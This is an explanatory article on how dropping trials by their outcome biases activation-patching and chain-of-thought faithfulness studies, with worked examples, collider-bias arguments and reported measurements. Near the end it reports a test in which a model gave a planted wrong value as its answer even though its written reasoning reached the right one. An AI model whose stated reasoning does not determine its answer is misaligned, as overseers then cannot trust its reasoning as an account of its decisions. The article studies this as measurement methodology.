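# How excluding trials by their outcome biases interpretability experiments

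## How patching experiments produce mechanism shares

Mechanistic interpretability researchers explain a neural network's behaviour by the computation inside it. In many experiments, they intervene on a language model by changing its internal state or its input text, then record what happens to the output. When several explanations of a behaviour compete, they repeat the intervention on hundreds or thousands of inputs and report the percentage of results that each explanation predicted. In many studies, researchers first drop runs if the model's answer was wrong before the intervention, the intervention changed nothing, or the output was unusable. These are all outcomes of the experiment, and selecting cases by outcome is a familiar source of error in medical trials. Whether it causes error here depends on what the experiments measure and how researchers calculate the percentages.

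### One trial, step by step

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. A stack of layers revises these lists one layer at a time. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the token with the highest logit is the most probable next token.

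Activation patching, or simply patching, replaces an activation in one run of the model with its value from another run. Current practice owes much to two guides, by Zhang and Nanda (2023), *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, and by Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), *How to use and interpret activation patching*. A stock example uses two landmarks and takes three runs:

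1. In the clean run, the model receives "The Colosseum is in" and nobody interferes. It answers "Rome".
2. In the source run, the model receives "The Eiffel Tower is in" and answers "Paris". The researcher saves its activations.
3. In the patched run, the model receives the Colosseum prompt again, but at one chosen layer and token the researcher overwrites the activation with the one saved from the source run. All later layers recompute from there.

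One intervention on one input, together with the output it produces, makes one trial. (Usage of "clean" varies. Zhang and Nanda give the name to the prompt that supplies the activation; Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, use it for the undisturbed state, as here.)

If the patched run yields "Paris", the copied activation carried enough information about the landmark to change the answer. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a browser tool that teaches the method to non-specialists, demonstrates this with a slightly longer prompt. Copying the layer-20 activation at the word "Tower" into the Colosseum run changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris". Because the two prompts differ only in the landmark, the patch can locate only what depends on the landmark. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that if the source were an Italian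 version of the Colosseum sentence, the same procedure would locate where the model represents the language.

If the answer stays "Rome", the patched component may still matter. The model might switch to "Paris" only when two separate components both carry information about the Eiffel Tower, in which case patching either one alone leaves "Rome" in place. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this arrangement as a circuit that behaves like a logical AND. Lincroft and colleagues conclude that the relevant information sits elsewhere, which is the simplest reading of an unchanged answer.

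### The readout

The number or answer by which a researcher scores a trial is its readout. The simplest readout is the answer itself. A finer one is the logit difference, in this case the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Zhang and Nanda rescale it so that 0 stands for the undisturbed Colosseum run and 1 for the Eiffel Tower run. With LD for the logit difference:

effect of the patch = (LD patched − LD clean) / (LD source − LD clean)

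Suppose the logit difference is −4 in the clean run and +5 in the source run. A patch that brings it to +2 scores 6/9, or about 0.67, and "Paris" now has a higher logit than "Rome". A patch elsewhere that brings it only to −1 scores 3/9. It closes a third of the gap, but "Rome" still has the higher logit, so the answer doesn't change. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference largely for this reason. Many components usually contribute to the answer, and a discrete readout detects only the one that happens to push the logit difference over the threshold.

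They warn, however, that a patch can raise the score merely by damaging the model. If the damaged model favours neither city, the logit difference moves to 0. With the numbers above, the score is then 4/9, even though no information about Paris passed between the runs.

To find out which of several mechanisms produced an answer, researchers can design the inputs so that each mechanism leads to a different answer. This makes the answer itself the natural readout again.

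### Sorting trials among competing mechanisms

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, built such inputs to study how models look up paired items in a text. In their illustration the clean text runs: Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. The question is what Tim loves, and the right answer is tea. The source text reshuffles the pairs, so that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and it asks what Ann loves. The researchers then copy the activation at the last token, at a layer just before the model looks up the answer, from the source run into the run on the clean text. Three mechanisms now predict three different answers:

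- A positional mechanism stores a place in the list. Ann came second in the source text, so the model returns the second item of the clean text, jam.
- A lexical mechanism stores the name in the question. The model looks for Ann in the clean text and returns ale.
- A reflexive mechanism stores a pointer to the answer, pie. The model finds pie in the clean text and returns it.

If the patch has no effect, the answer remains tea.

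This separates only the mechanisms on the researchers' list. Pie is also the answer of the source run, so a patch that carried over the finished answer would look reflexive. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested for this with a second set of inputs, in which the source answer (cod, say) appears nowhere in the clean text. A patch carrying the finished answer would still make the model output cod, but a patch carrying a pointer would not, because there would be nothing to point to. The model did not give the absent answer when they patched at their chosen layer, but it did when they patched one layer later, so the patch at the chosen layer had carried a pointer.

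Every trial in a study of this kind falls into one of four groups. A trial matches mechanism *k* if its output fits that mechanism on the list, is unaffected if its output is unchanged, and is unexplained if its output changes but matches no listed mechanism. A trial is invalid if its output cannot be scored or the intervention failed a check. The counts below are invented, for 1,000 trials on lists of 20 pairs.

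| Group | Answer after the patch | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the positional mechanism | jam | 300 |
| Matches the lexical mechanism | ale | 200 |
| Matches the reflexive mechanism | pie | 100 |
| Unchanged | tea | 250 |
| Changed but unexplained | any of the other 16 items | 100 |
| Invalid | no readable answer | 50 |

The mechanism share of *k* is the fraction of trials whose output matches what mechanism *k* predicts, and its value depends on which trials are in the denominator. With all 1,000 trials in the denominator, the positional mechanism has an all-trial share of 300/1,000, or 30 per cent. With only the 700 trials whose output changed to another readable answer, it has an affected-trial share of 300/700, or 43 per cent. With only the 600 trials that match some mechanism on the list, its share is 300/600, or 50 per cent. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) uses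 this last denominator in its main comparison of 22 models.

Sorting trials into groups involves some judgement. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the answers none of their mechanisms predicted tended to lie close to the position the positional mechanism predicted. Such an answer may well come from a positional mechanism that works imprecisely, but an exact-match rule counts it as unexplained. Matches can also occur by chance. If a patch scrambled the answer at random among 20 items, each mechanism would still match about one trial in twenty. A study that reads only the next token may need no invalid group, since it can count a nonsensical token as unexplained, but a study that lets the model write at length cannot do this as easily.

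### Potential outcomes and the estimand

In statistics, a potential outcome is the output that an input would give under a stated condition, whether or not anyone ran that condition. In the landmark example, the Colosseum prompt has two potential outcomes, the answer without the patch and the answer with it. The effect of the patch on that prompt is the difference between them.

In medicine one of the two is always missing. As *Causal Machine Learning for Healthcare and Precision Medicine* (2022) explains, a doctor can observe a patient's result under treatment A or under treatment B, but never both at the same time. A language model is a more convenient subject, because a researcher can run it on the same input with and without the intervention. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, notes that the network adds no randomness of its own: once the input and the intervention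 are fixed, so is the output. (Where a study draws the model's answers at random from its probabilities, the researcher has to fix the random seed or repeat the runs.)

Some exclusions are possible only because interpretability researchers can run the same trial with and without a patch. They can then identify every trial the patch didn't affect and exclude them all. Doctors can't identify every patient a drug didn't affect, because they would have to observe each patient both with and without the drug. Running both versions also often lets researchers directly observe what biostatisticians call principal strata, which are groups defined by how a subject would respond under every condition compared. But when a patched run produces gibberish, rerunning it under the same conditions can't reveal what a readable answer would have been.

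The estimand is the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate, including the population of inputs it refers to. For the invented study above, it might be the proportion of all 20-pair lists the template can generate for which overwriting the last token's activation at layer 18 yields the answer that the positional mechanism predicts. Asiaee expresses patching scores as averages over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions, and shows that changing either distribution changes the claim. One of his examples swaps a random selection of internal units between two runs. Raising each unit's chance of being swapped from 10 to 50 per cent changes the score from a measure of how well an explanation holds up under mild disturbance to a much more severe test.

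The estimand also depends on the direction of the patch. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish denoising, which copies an activation from a run that shows the behaviour into a run that does not, from noising, which does the reverse. In the AND arrangement described earlier, denoising one component changes nothing, while noising either one breaks the behaviour. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the two directions measure different quantities. They also used each direction to rank a model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, and compared the rankings. The rank correlation was 0.996 on a grammar task in which the paired prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. It was 0.15 in GPT-2 medium on a task of naming the person who receives an object, where the paired prompts differ more.

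The percentage a study reports is an estimate of its estimand. A share computed from 1,000 independent trials lies within about 4.3 percentage points of the true value with 95 per cent confidence, according to a standard bound that Asiaee applies to patching scores. More trials shrink that margin but do not correct a mismatch between the trials a study keeps and the population its conclusion describes.

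### Three rules for leaving trials out

An exclusion rule decides which trials enter the reported result. Three such rules are common in patching studies.

Researchers drop inputs that the model gets wrong without any intervention, because a behaviour must be present before anyone can trace its cause. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, defines a clean prompt as one on which the model shows the desired behaviour. The rule also avoids ambiguity when sorting trials. If the model had wrongly answered "jam" about Tim before the patch, "jam" after the patch would count both as unchanged and as a match for the positional mechanism. But the rule can exclude many prompts. Zhang and Nanda used 145 pairs of factual prompts on which the model GPT-2 XL was right only 49.0 per cent of the time, so a strict version would have removed about half of the prompts.

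Researchers drop trials in which the patch doesn't change the answer because these trials seem to leave the competing mechanisms nothing to explain. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) reports that, in one set of 2,048 cases, transplanting internal values changed the output in 2,027, and two follow-up checks both held in 2,016 of those. That count excludes the other 21 cases. Kadu and colleagues apply a related screen to whole runs, excluding those whose readout barely varies because they "carry little signal".

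Researchers drop trials whose outputs they can't score because those outputs count neither for nor against any mechanism. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) reports a patching scan of 33 changed cases and 33 matched controls, after removing outputs that had reached the length limit.

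## When an exclusion rule changes the question and when it biases the answer

To drop an input that the model gets wrong, a researcher needs only the unpatched run. Dropping a trial in which the patch changed nothing also requires the patched run, which creates a different risk, because selecting trials by the outcome of the patch could bias the answer.

### Prompt, unpatched run or patched run

Some exclusion rules depend only on the prompt. A researcher might keep only lists of 20 pairs, or only prompts in which every name is a single token. The result may not hold for other prompts, but every condition uses the same prompts, so any difference between conditions still comes from the patch.

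Rules that use the unpatched run work the same way. Whether the unpatched model places the Colosseum in Rome is a fixed property of the prompt, like its length, so no patch can change it. Similarly, Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins (2004), in *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias*, point out that volunteering cannot bias a medical trial that assigns treatments at random after the patients have agreed to take part. The volunteers may differ from other patients, but random assignment makes the treatment groups comparable.

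The parallel fails if the model samples its answers at random. Suppose it gets a certain kind of prompt right half the time. If a researcher keeps only the prompts it happened to get right and uses those same runs as the baseline, the baseline accuracy is 100 per cent. A patch that did nothing would then seem to halve accuracy. Sampling new unpatched answers for the baseline solves this.

Narrowing the population can still change the result substantially. Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that a patching score includes interaction effects, which measure how much one component's effect depends on the state of the others. When these effects are large, a conclusion can depend on the prompt, so a component that matters on the retained prompts may not matter on the excluded ones.

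An exclusion rule that depends on the patched run can keep different inputs with and without the patch. In an invented study of 1,000 factual prompts, half are easy and half are hard. The model correctly answers 90 per cent of the easy prompts and 50 per cent of the hard ones. The patch changes none of these answers but lowers the probability the model assigns to them, and the researcher keeps only runs in which that probability exceeds a threshold. Every run passes without the patch, but with it only the 500 easy prompts and 100 of the hard ones pass. The model answers half of those 100 correctly.

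| Condition | Easy prompts kept | Hard prompts kept | Correct among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the patch | 500 | 500 | 700 of 1,000 (70 per cent) |
| With the patch | 500 | 100 | 500 of 600 (83 per cent) |

The patch appears to raise accuracy by 13 percentage points, although it didn't change any answers. The whole increase comes from a change in which trials are counted.

Every prompt ran in both conditions, so the researcher can fix this by removing the 400 failed prompts from both. Accuracy is then 83 per cent in each, and the false effect disappears. But the result now covers only prompts that pass the threshold under this patch, and another patch might leave a different set.

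### Collider bias

A causal diagram, which has an arrow from each cause to its effect, shows where the false effect came from. In the diagram for the invented study, an arrow runs from the patch to retention, because the patch lowers the model's probabilities. Arrows also run from prompt difficulty to both retention and correctness, but none runs from the patch to correctness.

Retention is a collider because the patch and prompt difficulty both affect it. Across all runs, the patch and difficulty are unrelated, since every prompt runs under both conditions. Among retained runs, they become associated because a patched run that passed the threshold probably had an easy prompt. Easy prompts get more correct answers, so the patch becomes associated with correctness too.

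Hernán and colleagues explain the principle with a gene variant and smoking, both of which cause heart disease. Suppose the variant and smoking are unrelated in the population. Among heart patients, those without the variant are more likely to smoke, because something else must have caused their disease. A study of heart patients alone would find a link between the variant and smoking that doesn't exist in the population.

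Their drug trial example has the same diagram as the invented patching study. Some HIV patients receive antiretroviral drugs, and side effects drive some of them out of the trial. Patients with badly damaged immune systems, who are the most likely to develop AIDS, also tend to leave. Even if the drugs do nothing to prevent AIDS, they seem to work among the patients who remain, because a treated patient who stayed despite the side effects probably had a healthier immune system to begin with. Assigning the drugs at random doesn't prevent this, because patients leave after the assignment.

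Bareinboim and Pearl (2012), in *Controlling Selection Bias in Causal Inference*, likewise state that randomised experiments cannot remove selection bias, and add that researchers can hardly detect it. It is much easier to detect in patching experiments, because a researcher who saves the dropped runs can calculate the result with and without the exclusion rule, if those runs produced output that can be scored.

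### Evidence from political science

Social scientists call a variable post-treatment if they measure it after the intervention and the intervention could have affected it. Conditioning on such a variable means using it to drop cases, divide them into subgroups or adjust a statistical model. *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) checked how often political scientists do this by examining all 75 articles with experiments that three leading journals published from 2012 to 2014.

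Researchers conditioned on a post-treatment variable in 35 of the 75 articles (46.7 per cent). In 19, they dropped or subdivided cases based on such a variable, and in nine, they conditioned on a variable that their own article showed was affected by the treatment. Some of the results may still be sound. For example, one team dropped only seven of 248 participants for failing to follow instructions, and Montgomery and colleagues doubt that this changed its findings much.

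To show how large the distortion can be, they ran their own experiment with 1,234 people recruited online. Everyone read a short biography of Allison Eid, a judge on the Colorado Supreme Court. For a randomly chosen group, the biography also said that Donald Trump had named her as a possible nominee to the US Supreme Court. Most participants were Democrats, and the extra fact lowered support for keeping her in office by 0.21 points on a four-point scale.

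The researchers had asked participants, after they read the biography, how close Eid's politics were to their own, and now split them by their answers. The extra fact seemed to raise support by 0.26 points among those who felt close to her and lower it by 0.46 among the rest. Both estimates were statistically significant, but they were biased because the mention of Trump had changed which people fell into each subgroup. It had made Eid look more conservative, moving her average rating from 3.8 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The people who felt close to her were therefore more conservative in the group that read about Trump (4.6 on the same scale) than in the group that did not (3.7).

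Montgomery and colleagues also re-analysed two published studies. The first was a laboratory game in which one player, the enforcer, could punish others for not contributing to a common pot. The original researchers had dropped cases in which the enforcer punished someone who had contributed, and had adjusted for behaviour in earlier rounds. One question was whether players became less willing to help an enforcer on a fixed salary when they knew less about what others had done. In the full data, the estimated effect was −0.58 and not statistically significant. With the exclusions and adjustments, it was −0.72 and significant. The estimated effect of letting the enforcer keep the fines when players had limited information went from −0.37 to −0.92, though neither estimate was significant.

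The second study, unlike the first, rightly kept everyone in the analysis. Its researchers had arranged for politicians to write to constituents who disagreed with them on a policy, and found that a letter raised approval of the politician by 13.5 percentage points. Montgomery and colleagues tried dropping people who failed a manipulation check, meaning that they didn't remember a letter. When they dropped such people only from the group that had been sent the policy letter, the estimate rose to 23.2 points. When they dropped them from both groups, it fell to 9.7 points and was no longer significant, with 66 of the original 193 people left.

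The figure is higher because people who already liked the politician were more likely to remember the letter, so excluding recipients who didn't remember it left a friendlier group. Before the experiment, average approval of the politician was 0.17 in the comparison group and 0.28 in the group due to receive the letter, a difference that could easily be chance. Among recipients who later remembered the letter, average approval before the experiment was 0.56.

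In the second analysis, Montgomery and colleagues applied the same rule to both groups, but this did not guarantee a fair comparison, because people who remember a letter after receiving one may differ from people who report a letter after receiving none. Similarly, two patching conditions that each retain 600 of 1,000 prompts may retain different prompts, which the researcher can check by comparing the two lists.

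An exclusion rule can bias the answer even when it removes few cases. In simulations of a treatment with no effect, Montgomery and colleagues dropped the 15 per cent of cases with the highest values of a post-treatment variable. The estimated effect could be strongly positive or strongly negative, depending on how the treatment influenced that variable. The estimate was correct only when the treatment didn't influence the variable. They advise filtering only on variables measured before the treatment.

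### The size of the selection gap

The selection gap is the result among retained trials minus the result among all trials. Let A be the score of a trial, for example 1 if the output matches the positional mechanism and 0 if not. Let C be 1 if the researcher retains the trial and 0 if not. E stands for the average over all trials, and P(C = 1) for the fraction retained. Then:

result among retained trials = E[AC] / P(C = 1)

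selection gap = E[AC] / P(C = 1) − E[A] = (E[AC] − E[A] × P(C = 1)) / P(C = 1)

selection gap = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

The numerator in the last step is the covariance Cov(A, C), which is positive if retained trials tend to score higher than dropped ones and negative if they tend to score lower.

In the invented counts for the 20-pair lists, 300 of the 1,000 trials matched the positional mechanism, and all 300 were among the 700 affected trials with a readable answer. So E[A] is 0.3, P(C = 1) is 0.7 and E[AC] is 0.3. The covariance is 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.09, and dividing it by 0.7 gives 0.129. This is the difference between the share of affected trials that matched, 43 per cent, and the share of all trials that matched, 30 per cent.

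The identity holds however the exclusions came about. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) traces it to Hartley and Ross's 1954 work on ratio estimates. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) applies it to tests of whether a model's written reasoning determines its answer. In those tests, keeping only correctly answered problems raised one model's score by 7.4 percentage points.

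The gap is zero if the researcher drops nothing, or if score and retention are uncorrelated. For a score of 0 or 1, the second condition means that the mechanism share is the same among the dropped trials as among the retained ones. A little algebra puts the identity in a form that makes this easier to see:

selection gap = fraction dropped × (average score of retained trials − average score of dropped trials)

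If scores lie between 0 and 1, the average over the kept trials cannot differ from the average over all trials by more than the fraction dropped. In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, the exclusion removed only 21 of 2,048 cases, about 1 per cent. Even if both follow-up checks would have failed in all 21, including them would lower the success rate only from 99.5 to 98.4 per cent. But a rule that removes half the prompts could shift the average by as much as 0.5.

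Meng splits the gap into three factors: the correlation between a case's score and whether it is retained, the square root of the ratio of dropped to retained cases, and the standard deviation of the score. In the list example these are 0.43, 0.65 and 0.46, and their product is again 0.129. Running more prompts under the same rule does not by itself shrink any of them.

Even a tiny correlation can matter when the sample is a small part of the population. Meng estimates from survey data on the 2016 US presidential election that the correlation between supporting Trump and reporting it was about −0.005. With that correlation, an estimate of his vote share from the answers of 2.3 million people (1 per cent of eligible voters) would be no more accurate than one from a random sample of about 400.

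Pan and Pan distinguish two ways the covariance can arise in studies that keep only correct answers. Harder problems may lower both the chance of a correct answer and the score, in which case the rule selects easier problems. Or the model may have two routes to a correct answer, written reasoning and a shortcut. Correctness is then a collider, and the two routes become associated among correct answers even if they are independent across all answers. A researcher cannot tell which of these happened from the size of the gap alone.

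When a study compares two conditions, the error in the difference is one condition's gap minus the other's. In the confidence example, the gap is 13 points with the patch and zero without it, so the estimated effect is off by 13 points. A rule that uses only the prompt or a repeatable unpatched run retains the same inputs in both conditions. If the patch changes no scores, the two gaps are equal and cancel, so such a rule cannot create an effect where there is none. It can still make a real effect look larger or smaller than it is in the full population if the patch affects retained and dropped inputs differently.

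### The same number can be right or wrong

Researchers disagree about whether to call these errors selection bias. Epidemiologists have traditionally used the term whenever an association among the people selected differs from the one among everyone eligible. *A potential outcomes approach to selection bias* (2020) argues that, under this definition, whether there is bias can depend on how a researcher measures the association, and that the definition gives little guidance on finding or controlling the bias. Hernán and colleagues reserve the term for collider bias. Keeping only prompts the model answers correctly causes selection bias under the traditional definition whenever the patch affects the excluded prompts differently, but not necessarily under theirs, because the patch doesn't affect which prompts are kept.

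It is more useful to ask which estimand the number is supposed to match. Mathur and Shpitser (2024), in *Simple graphical rules for assessing selection bias*, give the example of a company that introduces flexible working to reduce sick days. The programme may also affect who stays with the company, and people with chronic illnesses may be among those it persuades to stay. They distinguish three quantities that the company might want:

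- the average effect on everyone who has ever worked there;
- the average effect on the people who work there now;
- the difference between the sick days of the staff it would have with the programme and those of the staff it would have without it.

Mathur and Shpitser call the last of these the net treatment difference. It is not generally a causal effect, because it doesn't compare the same people under two conditions, but a manager planning next year's staffing may still want to know it.

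When a patching study runs every input with and without the patch and applies its exclusion rule separately to each condition, the filtered comparison is exactly a net treatment difference. In the confidence example, if a product showed users only answers above the probability threshold, the patch would raise the accuracy of what users saw by 13 points, from 70 to 83 per cent. But the patch's effect on which answers the model gives is zero, so 13 points would be the wrong figure for it.

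Whether a mechanism's share is biased also depends on the question. In the list example, 43 per cent is the correct share of new, readable answers that fit the positional mechanism. But patching a list prompt produces the positional answer 30 per cent of the time, so 43 per cent overstates that rate by 13 points.

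## Keeping only inputs the model answered correctly

To study how a model gets answers right, researchers need examples that it answered correctly. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how two older language models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete factual sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". They kept only the sentences that the model completed correctly (here, with "Apple"), which left 1,209 for GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J. Blocking the last token from receiving information from the company's name at some layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60 per cent. If the model had named the wrong owner, the same fall would have helped to explain the mistake instead of how the model retrieves a fact.

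The filter also has a practical use, because the patching score can mislead when the model is wrong. Suppose the model wrongly places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, with a logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" of −3 in the source run and −4 in the clean run. The score divides the effect of a patch by the gap between these two values, which is now only 1. A patch that raises the logit difference by 1 therefore gets the full score of 1, even though the model still answers "Rome". With the original figures of +5 and −4, the same patch would have scored 1/9.

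*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of multiple-choice questions, applies patching only to pairs of prompts that the model answers correctly and that have different answers. Requiring both answers to be correct can exclude many pairs. If a model is right 70 per cent of the time and its errors on the two prompts are unrelated, it answers both correctly in only 49 per cent of pairs.

Even when the model's answers are repeatable, keeping only the inputs it answered correctly limits the result to those inputs. For example, Geva and colleagues found that attention heads extracted the answer in about 70 per cent of predictions, but this figure covers only correct predictions.

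### Filters in earlier studies

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, one of the first large patching studies, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used only facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. In each of their 1,000 sentences, the model's continuation named the right object before any other capitalised word. They added noise to the name of the sentence's subject, restored one activation at a time, and measured how far the probability of the right word recovered. That probability averaged 27.0 per cent before the noise and 8.5 per cent after it. For a fact the model gets wrong, the right word would probably start with a low probability, so the noise could not lower it much and a patch would have little to restore.

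To test two larger models, Meng and colleagues reused these sentences and dropped those for which the model being tested predicted a different word. Their results for the larger models therefore cover only facts that GPT-2 XL also predicted correctly.

Later researchers have not applied the filter consistently. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) starts from 1,000 facts and keeps those that GPT-2 XL recalls. Zhang and Nanda drew 200 arithmetic prompts and discarded any that GPT-J answered wrongly. In the same paper, they patched 200 prompts from a Python documentation-completion task and mention no filter for it. Their small model gets that task right only 56 per cent of the time.

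*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small identifies an indirect object. For example, after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". The paper proposes that a circuit of 26 attention heads, a small part of the network, produces most of this behaviour. It averaged over all the prompts generated for the study. Keeping only the prompts the model answered correctly would hardly have changed the sample, because the model gave the right name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3 per cent of 100,000 prompts.

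However, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports only 79.7 per cent accuracy for the same model on the same task, probably because it defines a correct answer differently. Wang and colleagues required the right name to score higher than just the other name, while a stricter test would require it to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary. A correctness filter could therefore remove less than 1 per cent of the prompts or about a fifth of them, depending on a definition that readers might easily overlook.

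Practice also varies in research on chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Pan and Pan examined 18 papers on whether this reasoning determines the answer and on related methods, and they name two that restricted a reported analysis to correct answers. Arcuschin and colleagues did so when looking for illegitimate shortcuts in solutions to Putnam mathematics competition problems. Bogdan and colleagues did so when measuring the importance of reasoning steps on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but balanced correct and incorrect answers in a separate analysis of mathematics problems.

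Other papers in the review used correctness only to select training data or examples to show readers, which doesn't affect the denominator of a reported score. Some filtered on agreement instead, keeping questions that the model answered the same way with and without written reasoning, whether or not the answer was right. Pan and Pan chose the papers in order to compare methods, so the review can't show how common filtering on correctness is across the field.

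### A measured gap in arithmetic

Pan and Pan measured the effect of a correctness filter on arithmetic problems in which later steps use the results of earlier ones. In an invented example, S1 = 5 + 4, S2 = S1 × 3 and S3 = S2 − S1, so the answer is 18. The intervention replaces the result of one step with a fixed value. Setting S2 to 12, for instance, changes the right answer to 12 − 9 = 3. A program calculates the new answer, and the trial counts as compliant if the model gives it. Trials can be scored this way whether or not the model solved the original problem.

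They ran both versions of each problem on four models whose accuracy was below 100 per cent. The table below gives the compliance rates on wrongly answered problems, calculated from their published counts.

| Model | Problems | Solved correctly | Compliance, all problems | Compliance, solved problems | Compliance, unsolved problems | Selection gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
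| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 79.0% | 44.0% | 45.6% | 38.1% | +1.6 (−3.4 to +6.6) |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 200 | 66.5% | 55.5% | 57.9% | 50.7% | +2.4 (−2.6 to +7.2) |
| GLM-5.3 | 1,000 | 51.5% | 50.7% | 58.1% | 42.9% | +7.4 (+4.3 to +10.4) |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 300 | 48.3% | 52.7% | 58.6% | 47.1% | +6.0 (+0.2 to +11.8) |

All four gaps are positive, but only those for GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-v4-flash are individually significant, and DeepSeek-v4-flash's only barely (p = 0.046). GLM-5.2's gap is small partly because the filter removes only 21 per cent of its problems. Two other models solved every problem, so their gaps are zero.

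Pan and Pan specified their main test in advance. It compared solved and unsolved problems within each model, then combined the results across the four models. The odds of compliance were 1.70 times as high on solved problems as on unsolved ones (p < 0.000001). GLM-5.3 supplied most of the data, but the association remained significant without it (p = 0.025).

Some association between accuracy on the original problem and compliance was to be expected. The model solves the edited problem from scratch, so compliance amounts to accuracy on a slightly different problem, and a model that can solve one version can often solve the other. The gaps are still real, but a filter might have a larger or smaller effect on activation patching, or on reasoning about ordinary text. Arithmetic is the only task on which Pan and Pan measured gaps when accuracy was less than perfect.

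The scoring of missing answers also had a small effect on the gap. GLM-5.3 gave no readable answer in 72 of its 1,000 trials, and Pan and Pan counted these as non-compliant. It had failed to solve the problem in 41 of these trials, so the rule lowered compliance more over all problems than over solved ones. Leaving out the missing answers reduces GLM-5.3's gap from 7.4 to 7.1 points. Across the four models, the gap shrinks by 0.1 to 0.8 points, and GLM-5.2's falls from 1.6 to 0.9.

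### Easier problems or shortcuts

Pan and Pan looked for evidence of both possible sources of these gaps, the selection of easier problems and collider bias from shortcuts.

GLM-5.3 solved 515 of its 1,000 problems, complied on 507, and did both on 299. If solving and complying were unrelated, it would have done both on about 261. The 38 extra problems produce the selection gap. The problems were grouped by the number of operations an intervention could edit, to see how much of the gap is associated with easier problems.

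The same calculation within each group, added up over all the groups, gives an expected 277 instead of 261. So 16 of the 38 surplus problems reflect differences between groups: problems with few operations tend to have higher rates of both success and compliance. The other 22 come from within the groups, where GLM-5.3 complied more often on solved problems than on unsolved ones with the same number of operations. With A equal to 1 for a compliant trial, C equal to 1 for a solved problem, and D for the number of operations, the general form is:

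Cov(A, C) = Cov(E[A | D], E[C | D]) + E[Cov(A, C | D)]

The first term is the between-stratum part of the gap and the second is the within-stratum part. For GLM-5.3, the between-stratum part is 3.1 points, or 42.8 per cent of the gap (95 per cent interval 26.8 to 69.1), and the within-stratum part is 4.2 points, or 57.2 per cent. For DeepSeek-v4-flash, the estimated between-stratum share is 21.9 per cent, but the interval is so wide (−39 to 112) that we can learn little from it.

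The number of operations is an imperfect measure of difficulty, so these percentages don't measure how much of the gap is due to difficulty. GLM-5.3 solved 75 per cent of problems with one operation and complied on 92 per cent of them. With seven operations, it solved 42 per cent and complied on 32 per cent. But with 11 operations, it solved only 30 per cent and complied on 55 per cent, perhaps because those problems are long chains with few branches. When Pan and Pan grouped the same trials by how far the edit moved the right answer, the between-stratum part was only 26.6 per cent.

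They also tried to correct the filtered result by giving more weight to solved problems with many operations, which the filter had made too rare. This lowered the compliance estimate from 58.1 per cent to 56.4 or 55.5 per cent, depending on how they estimated the chance of a correct answer. The figure for all problems was 50.7 per cent, so the correction removed only 23 to 34 per cent of the gap. A researcher who had kept only the solved problems could not have known that the corrected estimate was still about five points too high.

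To look for shortcuts, Pan and Pan planted suggested answers in the problems, and about 70 per cent of the suggestions were correct. Under neutral wording, their detector found no case of a model copying a suggestion. The runs therefore don't support the collider explanation, but they don't rule it out, because the detector can't catch a model that silently copies a correct suggestion.

Shortcuts did appear in small follow-up tests where models were told to rely on a "definitive" value. When this value was wrong, DeepSeek-v4-pro gave it as the answer in all 12 cases. In one case, the model worked out the right answer in its written reasoning but still gave the planted value. A correctness filter would remove all 12 cases, although they are clear cases of the reasoning failing to determine the answer. The tests used separate deployments of the models, so they can't show how much shortcuts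 contributed to the gaps in the main runs.

### Circuits that reproduce successes but not errors

Researchers usually test a circuit by switching off the rest of the network and checking whether the circuit still behaves like the full model. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) ran this test separately on prompts the model got right and prompts it got wrong. A circuit passed on a wrongly answered prompt only if it gave the same wrong answer.

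One of their tasks was the one about Mary and John. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 test prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand, and circuits from three automated search methods, on all 884 errors and on 10,000 correct answers. The results below use mean ablation, which replaces everything outside the circuit with its average value over other prompts. The last column compares correct and wrong answers that the model was equally confident about.

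| Circuit | Agreement on correct answers | Agreement on errors | Difference in points | Difference at equal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 99.5% | 15.2% | 84.3 | 80.1 |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% | 85.5 | 79.8 |
| EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% | 57.4 | 39.5 |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% | 86.9 | 81.9 |

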